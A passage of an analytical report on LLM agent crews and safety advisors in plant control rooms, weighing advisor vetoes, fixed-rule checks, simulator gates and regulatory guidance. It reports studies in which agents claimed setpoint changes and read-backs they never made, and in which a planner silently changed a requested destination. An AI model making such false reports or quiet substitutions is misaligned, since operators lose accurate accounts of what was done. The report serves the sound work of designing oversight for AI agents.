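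Across 15 models, the teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The researchers also gave three of the tasks to groups of people:

| Correct choices | Before discussion, with partial facts | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

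The agents did better than people when they had all the facts but worse when they had to get them from each other. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third for the agents. People also have trouble sharing what they know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod in which groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member held.

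According to Li and colleagues, agents can use a fact once somebody states it, but they don't ask what the others might know, and they agree too early based on what they all already know. Different prompts and longer discussions did not remove the problem, and larger groups did worse.

A control-room crew should do better than these teams. Li and colleagues did not tell the agents that their information differed, whereas everyone in a crew knows that the turbine operator watches the turbine. The tasks were also designed so that the shared facts always support a wrong answer. But an advisor could still notice a slow change in the water level and say nothing because it assumes the others have seen it too.

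Simple communication rules improved the teams' results substantially. On a message bus, the designer could require each agent to report the readings only it can see, and any trend it has noticed, before the crew discusses a diagnosis.

### An advisor who arrived too late

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) gives the clearest record of a human advisor in a fast-moving event. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, the Ohio plant lost one of the two main pumps that supply water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor's water circuit. The reactor shut down automatically half a minute later. A false signal then closed the valves supplying the steam that drove the other pump. An operator tried to start the emergency water supply but pressed the wrong two buttons. The shift supervisor corrected this within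 about a minute, but both emergency pumps and two of their valves failed. The steam generators received no water for nearly 12 minutes and boiled almost dry.

The shift technical advisor was on a 24-hour shift and asleep about half a mile from the plant. The rules gave him 10 minutes to reach the control room. He arrived about 15 minutes after the reactor shut down, just as the crew was restoring the water supply. Nobody asked him for technical advice. The supervisor had him consult the emergency plan and telephone the NRC. In his first call he couldn't describe the event properly because he had missed most of it.

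A year later, NRC staff surveyed the industry and found only three plants that did not have an advisor, or a senior operator qualified as one, in or near the control room on each shift. They took no further general action on the problem.

An LLM advisor doesn't sleep or drive to work, but breaches in NRT-Bench came so quickly that its advice could still come too late if it needed several exchanges to reach a conclusion. A designer who activates the advisor only when an alarm sounds, and gives it only a short summary, also puts it in much the same position as the Davis-Besse advisor, who received a poor report by telephone.

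The crew missed another kind of warning that night. A relief valve on the reactor circuit opened and failed to close. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had required plants to install acoustic monitors that detect this fault, and the one at Davis-Besse was available. But its small meters were on a panel about seven feet from the operator's station, and he did not look at them. He judged from another instrument that the valve had closed. As a precaution, he also shut a second valve in the same line, which stopped the loss of water.

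A message can be in the bus's log without the senior operator having read it. A designer could make the software hold a high-impact action until the senior operator has acknowledged the advisor's latest warning. This would add a short delay to every such action, including urgent ones.

### A warning that the supervisor heard

During the same event, the supervisor held off using a last-resort cooling method even though other people gave the right advice. In this method, pumps force water directly into the reactor circuit and the hot water leaves through the relief valve. An operator recommended it twice, and a manager told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it if no emergency pump was working within a minute. The written procedure called for it once both steam generators were dry.

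The supervisor expected the ordinary water supply to return soon, and he knew that the last resort would release radioactive water into the containment building and close the plant for days. He later told the investigators, "Well, it's a pretty drastic step." None of the control-room crew fully realised that the procedure's conditions had been met, because the gauges were hard to read at low levels and the computer display of safety data was out of service.

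The water supply returned and the reactor suffered no major damage despite the wait, but the NRC team warned that a longer delay could have had serious consequences. It concluded that operators will naturally explore the alternatives before taking a step with a high economic cost, and that procedures for such steps need precise, clear instructions.

How much of this applies to LLM agents depends on the cause. An operator agent doesn't fear a cleanup bill, but it might hesitate in the same way if its instructions told it to keep the plant producing power. The difficulty of seeing that the conditions had been met applies more directly to agents. An operator can more easily put off acting on "Cooling is inadequate" than on a warning that gives the reading, the limit in the procedure and the time the plant passed it. The manager's advice was also useful because it set a condition and a deadline.

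### Agents that compromise with the expert

LLM agents may also fail to use good advice after reading it, even when they know it comes from the team's best-informed member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, a team of four ranks 15 items by their value for surviving a crash on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent NASA's expert reasoning. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted.

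The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the error of the expert working alone:

| Exercise | Expert not identified | Expert identified |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving on the Moon | 79% | 82% |
| Surviving at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

Naming the expert made no clear difference in any of the three exercises. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew had landed on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent praised these points, then proposed a compromise that moved the heater up. Judging from the transcripts, teams did worse when the other agents sought a compromise or the expert yielded, and better when the others deferred to the expert. The team's disadvantage also grew as the team went from two to eight agents.

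A ranking is easy to average in this way, but the choice between starting safety injection and waiting has no midpoint. A crew might still compromise by increasing flow slightly while it asks for another reading.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models, some as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on difficult questions. Teams that were not told who the expert was fell up to 41.1% short of an imaginary team that always picks a correct answer if any member has one. The paper reports this figure as if those teams had been told. For teams that knew which agent was strongest on each question, the same calculation gives shortfalls of about 4 to 24%, and those teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The evidence that agents waste expert advice is therefore weaker for these newer models than for the survival exercises, which used small models from 2024.

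These teams also had no chain of command, whereas a senior operator can adopt the advisor's view without winning a vote. The results therefore don't show directly how an NRT-Bench crew would behave. The closest match to a crew with named duties is a version of the student president exercise in which each agent was the expert on a different candidate. When the researchers told the team who the expert on each candidate was, its excess error fell from 66% to 17%, a change of about two standard errors. Clear responsibilities may help agents give warnings the right weight.

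Compromise does give teams some protection against a bad agent. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the survival exercises, the teams' results barely suffered. A senior operator that always deferred to its advisor would lose this protection, because it would follow the advisor even when the advisor was wrong.

### Safer answers that do not decide the outcome

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrating agent had the final say and consulted up to four others, one of which had a harmful goal. When it consulted all four, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. A safer answer therefore prevailed in at most three out of ten of the tasks where one was available. The other tasks did not all end in harm, but consulting more agents did not ensure that the best advice decided the outcome.

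Mao and colleagues also counted how safer advice was lost across 27,826 valid runs. The orchestrator never obtained the relevant evidence in 1,842 runs, excluded it in 634, and gave it too little weight in 1,090. Some runs may appear in more than one count, and another language model classified them. The counts still suggest that designers need to work on both delivery and persuasion. The tests included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, both from 2026, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

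Unlike the experimenters, an orchestrator facing conflicting advice can't know in advance which advisor is wrong. A senior operator's task is easier if the safety advisor cites a gauge that the operator can check.

### Does rank silence a warning?

A junior member of a crew may keep quiet because a superior has already decided. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, tried to reproduce this with LLM agents by replaying the accidents at Three Mile Island and at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986. Three agents of unequal rank played members of each crew, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. In each round the software announced the next event from the historical timeline, and the agents spoke in order of rank. Another agent then read the whole conversation and scored it on five measures:

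| Measure | What it captures | Three Mile Island (23 runs) | Chernobyl (19 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision delay | Time until someone names the right diagnosis or recovery action | 134 minutes on average | Never, in all runs |
| Incorrect procedure rate | Share of decisions and remarks about procedure that are wrong or misleading | 37% on average | 36% on average |
| Communication suppression | Share of concerns that an agent withholds or the others dismiss | 100% in every run | 100% in every run |
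| Authority pressure | Whether pressure from the top agent restricts the agents below it | 11 runs | All runs |
| Frame lock, from 0 to 10 | How firmly the team holds to a wrong diagnosis | 4.4 on average | 0.2 on average |

Ten of the 23 Three Mile Island runs passed (43.5%), as did ten of the 19 Chernobyl runs (52.6%). To pass, a run had to meet all the criteria that the researchers drew from the history of the accident in question. Every failure came from the incorrect procedure rate, to which the scoring agent gave values ranging from 0 to 100%.

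The deference that Xiao and colleagues measured was largely what they had asked for, although they treat the total suppression of dissent as emerging from the agents' interaction. The instructions for each role set its rank, how far it would yield to pressure from above, and its tendency to challenge or defer. In every run, a hidden moderator read each round and privately told agents to change course if they reached the right diagnosis too early, abandoned the historical mistake or challenged a superior out of character. The 134-minute delay, close to the historical 138 minutes, was also largely a result of the role instructions and the moderator.

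The need for a moderator is more informative than the scores. In pilot runs without one, agents found the right diagnosis much sooner and junior agents challenged their superiors. LLM crews may therefore be more willing to speak up than the human crews were. But both accidents are famous and were probably covered in the model's training data, so the agents may have recalled the diagnosis instead of working it out. A fairer test would use an invented accident, no moderator, and two sets of instructions that differ only in rank. It would also need to count withheld and dismissed warnings separately, because the suppression measure combines them.

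### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The reason for an objection may affect how seriously others take it. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to play devil's advocate. Groups produced more and better ideas when the dissent was sincere. The experiments did not test whether people heeded a correct warning about a hazard.

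An LLM safety advisor resembles the assigned critic because its instructions tell it to look for faults. If the operators know this, they may discount its objections as part of the job. Yet the medical dissenter described earlier also objected on instruction, and its team still gave better answers, so the comparison with people may apply only partly. A designer could test this by giving the senior operator the same objections with and without a statement of the advisor's instructions. Until someone does, it seems sensible to tell the advisor to object only when its assessment of the plant differs from the operators', so that each objection carries some information.

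### How much power should the advisor have?

A designer who finds that operators ignore good warnings may want to give the advisor a veto, but a veto also gives the advisor's false alarms more effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the operators make 50 errors and the advisor raises 45 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones. Suppose the senior operator follows 60% of the justified objections and 20% of the mistaken ones when they are only advice. Suppose also that these shares rise to 80% and 40% when the senior operator has to give a reason for overriding a veto.

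| Advisor's power | Errors that go ahead | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 50 | 0 |
| Advisory-only | 23 | 19 |
| Overridable veto | 14 | 38 |
| Binding veto | 5 | 95 |

The best choice depends on how much harm blocking a good action does. Let *c* be that harm divided by the harm from an error that goes ahead. Total harm is then proportional to the number of errors that go ahead plus *c* times the number of good actions blocked. With these invented numbers, a binding veto does the least harm when *c* is below about 0.16, an overridable veto when it is between 0.16 and 0.47, and advice alone when it is between 0.47 and about 1.4. Above that, the crew is better off without an advisor.

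When the plant is steady, most actions can wait, so *c* is close to zero. For safety injection during a leak, *c* could be about 1. The same advisor could therefore have a binding veto over a request to shut off cooling but only advise on a request to start it.

The usefulness of advice also depends on how well the senior operator can tell good objections from bad ones, which the health workers in Nigeria could barely do. If the senior operator followed 40% of each kind, 32 errors would go ahead instead of 23, and the crew would lose 38 good actions instead of 19.

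Automatic blocks can cause trouble in real plants. The false signal at Davis-Besse closed steam valves that normally take at least half an hour to prepare for reopening, which cut off the pump that was still working. NRC staff later considered requiring a device to close the second valve automatically when a relief valve stuck open. They decided against it, partly because a false signal could close the line when the crew needed it for cooling, making a core melt more likely. These cases involved conventional safety devices, but a mistaken language-model advisor with a binding veto could do the same kind of damage.

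A veto also can't make a crew act. At Davis-Besse the danger was waiting too long, and a veto would not have started the last-resort cooling. For such cases the advisor needs a different right, such as the right to send a warning that the senior operator must answer by a stated time, with either an order or a reason for waiting. If the operator doesn't answer, the software could pass the warning to a human.

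## Which checks should fixed rules make instead of an advisor agent?

Ordinary code can make some of the checks that a designer might give to a safety advisor. A *fixed-rule check*, run just before a command reaches the equipment, works well when engineers can specify in advance what makes the command unacceptable and the code can read the facts it needs from the plant. Questions that require interpreting the event, such as whether the crew has the right diagnosis, still need an advisor.

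### What engineers can verify in advance

The main advantage of rules is that an engineer can know before the plant starts how the software will treat each case. NRT-Bench, for example, grades actions with a lookup table that covers seven kinds of action, two groups of systems and three plant modes. That makes 42 entries, few enough for an engineer to read them all. The engineer still has to make sure that the entries are sensible and that the software reads the plant's mode correctly.

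Testers can only try a sample of the cases an LLM advisor could face, because its input is free text and changing readings. If the advisor makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 tests without a mistake, in situations that resemble those the plant will face. They should also repeat the tests whenever they change the model or its prompt.

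A faulty rule is easier to find and fix than a faulty advisor, because the rule gives the same wrong answer every time the case comes up, while the advisor may give it only occasionally.

### A robot crew with and without enforcement

In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that knows the rules still needs software to enforce them. A planning agent running on GPT-5.4 mini assigned work to pairs of robots. In a simulated rescue, a drone searched for a victim and a wheeled rover drove to the position the drone reported. In a delivery task, which used software stand-ins for both robots, a humanoid robot loaded objects onto a four-legged one.

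Each task had 20 missions, eight of them with an injected fault. The faults in the rescue were unavailable robots, destinations outside the permitted area, and missing or corrupted positions from the drone. The table shows the share of steps that reached a robot although they were invalid:

| Planner's information | Rescue | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 53% | 94% |
| Also the robots' skills | 23% | 29% |
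| Also the rules for the order of work | 23% | 26% |
| The same information, with code enforcing the rules | 0% | 0% |

Before each step, the enforcing code checked that the robot had the requested skill and was ready, that the destination was valid, and that the step came next in the permitted order. It also checked that any value unknown at planning time, such as the victim's position, had since arrived. To rule out differences in planning, the researchers ran identical delivery plans through the software with and without these checks. Without them, the software sent out nine invalid steps out of 35, and with them it sent out none.

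In the simulated rescue, all eight faulty steps reached the robots' control software when nothing enforced the rules. Six of them moved a robot, and in one case a rover drove towards a forbidden destination until the mission's five-minute limit. The other two caused no movement only because the navigation software rejected their malformed coordinates, which is itself a fixed-rule check. When code enforced the rules, it stopped all eight faulty steps and blocked no valid ones.

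A deliberate fault was present in 40% of the missions, so the rates of 23 to 29% don't show how often a robot crew would act unsafely in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues also wrote the code to detect these kinds of fault. Its perfect score is good evidence that enforcement works where instructions alone do not, but we can't infer much from it about how many real faults such code would cover.

Better information also changed the planner's mistakes. One request was to carry a red cube to a "rooftop helipad", which the robots could not reach. Without a list of skills, the planner invented one. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. With the full information, it silently changed the destination to a real place, the drop-off point.

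Liu and colleagues caught the plan with the drop-off point by requiring the destination to match the request. A check that only confirms the destination exists would have passed it. A control room would need a similar rule, because an operator agent that can't open the valve named in its instructions might choose another valve that works.

The planner's instructions and the code's checks came from the same written specification, which kept them consistent. But a mistake in the specification would affect both, and an advisor that read the same text would probably repeat it.

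### Refused commands on a real plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents adjust a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as similar equipment does for industrial dry rooms. In each of 14 live runs, an agent had to bring the humidity or temperature into a target range by changing a *setpoint*, the value that an automatic controller is set to maintain.

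A layer of ordinary code checked, for every command, whether the run allowed changes to the setpoint, whether the new value was within range, and whether a person had recently made a change. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. If a command passed, the code wrote the new value, read it back and logged the result.

The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands. Of those refused, 15 had a setpoint that was not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents still reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

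Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change or what limits applied, so the 41% refusal rate doesn't measure how often the agents issued dangerous commands. Some refusals may have blocked sensible actions. Eleven of the commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. A rule that is too narrow can therefore do the same kind of harm as an advisor's mistaken veto, although engineers can find such a rule more easily by looking for repeated refusals in the log.

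### Why the advisor should read the plant itself

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one run, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and it claimed to have read back the values for four of them. It saw twice that the setpoint had not changed, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

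An advisor that saw only these messages might have approved each change and then helped look for a fault in the equipment. Ordinary code can catch such false reports by comparing every claimed change with the log. The advisor needs the plant's readings for claims that can't be checked against the log, such as a report that a controller has stopped responding.

An advisor agent that is allowed to look things up may not do so. In tests on recorded incidents, Joo and Kim gave four models a tool for searching the plant's operating journal, and the models used it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis attempts. They did use lessons from the journal when these were in the prompt. A designer should therefore have the software put the current readings into the advisor's prompt before each review, instead of relying on the advisor to request them.

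In two live runs, the software did this for the operating agent and asked again for a tool call whenever the agent answered without one. In those runs, 31 to 38% of the agent's factual claims lacked support in the evidence it had just received, compared with 47 to 59% in similar but longer runs without these measures. The choice of model seems to matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the plant's readings each turn, and 4 to 19% of its claims lacked support, though it was also one of the two models that scored the claims.

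### Gates that combine rules and models

Some nuclear designs include a gate that is only partly a fixed rule. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) puts a Feasibility Gate and then a Safety Gate between an agent's plan and its execution on a simulated reactor. NuHF-Claw, the Tsinghua system that supports human operators, also has a gate.

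| Check | What it examines | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility Gate | Whether equipment works and each step has the inputs it needs | Plant data, but the paper doesn't specify whether a rule or a model interprets them |
| Safety Gate, first stage | Limits such as core temperature and control-rod withdrawal | Fixed rules |
| Safety Gate, final stage | The risk of the whole sequence of actions | A language model |
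| NuHF-Claw's safety gate | The risk of human error | A threshold on a probability that rests partly on a language model's estimate |

Kim and colleagues give the language model the final safety decision, but they don't specify whether it can approve a step that the rules have rejected. It shouldn't be able to, because if it can only add refusals, its mistakes may delay a good action but can't let through one that the rules forbid.

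When either gate rejects a step, another agent revises the plan and resubmits it. In one scenario it replaced equipment that was out of service, and in another it added steps to stabilise the plant first. Resubmission is useful, but each attempt gives a language-model gate another chance to make a mistake. If the gate wrongly passes an unsafe step 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes the step at least once in five attempts is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A fixed rule returns the same result however often an agent submits the same step in the same plant state. Kim and colleagues report three illustrative scenarios and no error rates, so the value of the combined gate is still unknown.

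NuHF-Claw's gate uses a Bayesian network to combine the chance that the operator will run out of time and the chance of a mistake in judgement into a single probability. A language model helps to estimate the chance of a mistake. If it underestimates that chance, the gate will use a wrong probability even if it applies its threshold correctly. The language model's estimate can also take up to 150 seconds, which may be too long in an accident.

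Xiao and colleagues tested the system with three graduate students on a reactor simulator, although another passage in the paper mentions six participants. The busiest of the three operator roles had a workload score of 56, compared with 33 and 37 for the other two. The researchers did not measure how often the gate stopped a bad suggestion or delayed a good one.

### Trying an action in a simulator first

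A command can be within every limit and still cause trouble a few minutes later. To catch such commands, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (*From Detection to Action*, 2026) ran each proposed action on a simulated copy of the plant. Mostly fixed rules then checked the predicted result against safety limits and a maximum recovery time. If a plan failed, the software returned it to the agents with the reason. If the agents found no acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system was to take over.

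The researchers tested the design on a simulated set of mixing tanks and a simulated chemical reactor:

| Runs in which the agents recovered from a fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks, five kinds of fault | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Chemical reactor, three kinds of fault | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The paper's totals for the tanks, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, appear to include ten runs without a fault. In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure if the conventional controls had to take over, so a failure did not necessarily mean an accident.

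Sending rejected plans back for correction fixed occasional slips but not persistent misunderstandings. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections and succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four and never recovered after the software rejected its plan. In the tank tests with a worn pump, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the devices it needed but often added the main pump. A rule that permits only the devices in the chosen plan would stop this error before the simulation.

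The two models are small and old, so newer ones may do better. The simulator's limits are more lasting, because it can test an action only against faults that engineers have modelled, and only after the software has identified the fault. If the crew mistakes a leak for an instrument fault, the simulator will predict what happens in a plant without a leak, where waiting looks safe. Vyas and colleagues also report average run times of 33 to 52 seconds, which are short enough for slow processes but too long for events that need a response within seconds.

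### What rules leave to the advisor

Rules catch only the problems that somebody foresaw, and they can miss even those if the readings they use are wrong. Operators of the air-handling plant learned from an incident that a status flag could show normal operation while the drying unit was going through an abnormal cycle. A rule that relied on the flag would have missed the problem. Somebody had to notice that the flag did not fit the other readings before the operators could write a better rule.

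A permitted action can be wrong in context. For example, reducing safety injection flow may be sensible after the crew has closed off the leak but dangerous while water is still escaping. In both cases, the operator agent proposing it may have the right role, stay within its limits and cite a real procedure. Code can check that the procedure exists, but deciding whether it fits the event requires a diagnosis.

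For the reactor leak, a reasonable division of the checks would be:

| Question | Main check |
|---|---|
| Does the valve exist, and is it working? | Fixed rule |
| Is the new value within the limits on size and total change? | Fixed rule |
| Did the change that an operator reported take place? | Fixed rule, using the log |
| Would the plan restore cooling if the diagnosis is right? | Simulator |
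| Is this a leak or a faulty instrument? | Advisor, with the plant's readings |
| Has the crew chosen the right procedure? | Advisor |
| Is the crew overlooking a necessary action? | Advisor, plus alarms for foreseen cases |

An advisor may not do its part well. Joo and Kim built nine tasks from their plant's records, each with a tempting wrong interpretation. In one, two unscheduled stops of a drying rotor looked like a fault, but the unit's own automatic control had caused them. When the four models saw only the names, units and quality of the readings, they avoided the wrong interpretation 60.5% of the time. The rate rose to 80.2% when the prompt also described the equipment, its known sensor faults and lessons from past incidents.

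Most of this gain came from tasks whose answers were in the added text. In the two diagnosis tasks whose lessons were missing from it, the rate changed by only +13 and −3 percentage points. Like rules, the advisor's knowledge therefore helps most with problems that someone has already understood and written down. A crew most needs an advisor during an unfamiliar accident, and these results give little reason to assume that a better description of the plant will be enough then.

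### What official guidance says about LLMs in safety decisions

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most direct official statement, that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the document with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and may invent plausible but false information.

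The guidance, which is advice to plant owners rather than law, accepts AI systems that give recommendations to operators. An advisory-only agent that reports to a human fits it most easily. A binding veto is harder to justify because the agent would then make a safety decision. A gate that gives a language model the final word is also harder to justify. An overridable veto falls between the advisory agent and the binding veto.

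CISA and its partners also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further errors, and suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors. They favour sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it continuing access to the network. An advisor could read plant data this way without being able to change anything.

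The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been more general. A review it published in October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC describes the existing framework as "generally sufficient" for AI but says some areas may need clearer guidance. Its summary sets no specific rule for LLMs in safety decisions.

In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear uses. According to the news outlet MeriTalk, the principles call for continuous monitoring, a modular approach, reliable data and clear documentation. Keeping fixed rules separate from the advisor would fit the modular approach, since engineers could test the rules in isolation and replace the advisor without changing them.

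The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes gaps in the NRC's guides that are more relevant to advisors. The guides on safety-related software are adequate for AI but may need additions. In radiation protection, companies may have a commercial incentive to use LLMs as advisors that track regulations and recommend actions, but the guides imply that only certified professionals are allowed to do certain tasks.
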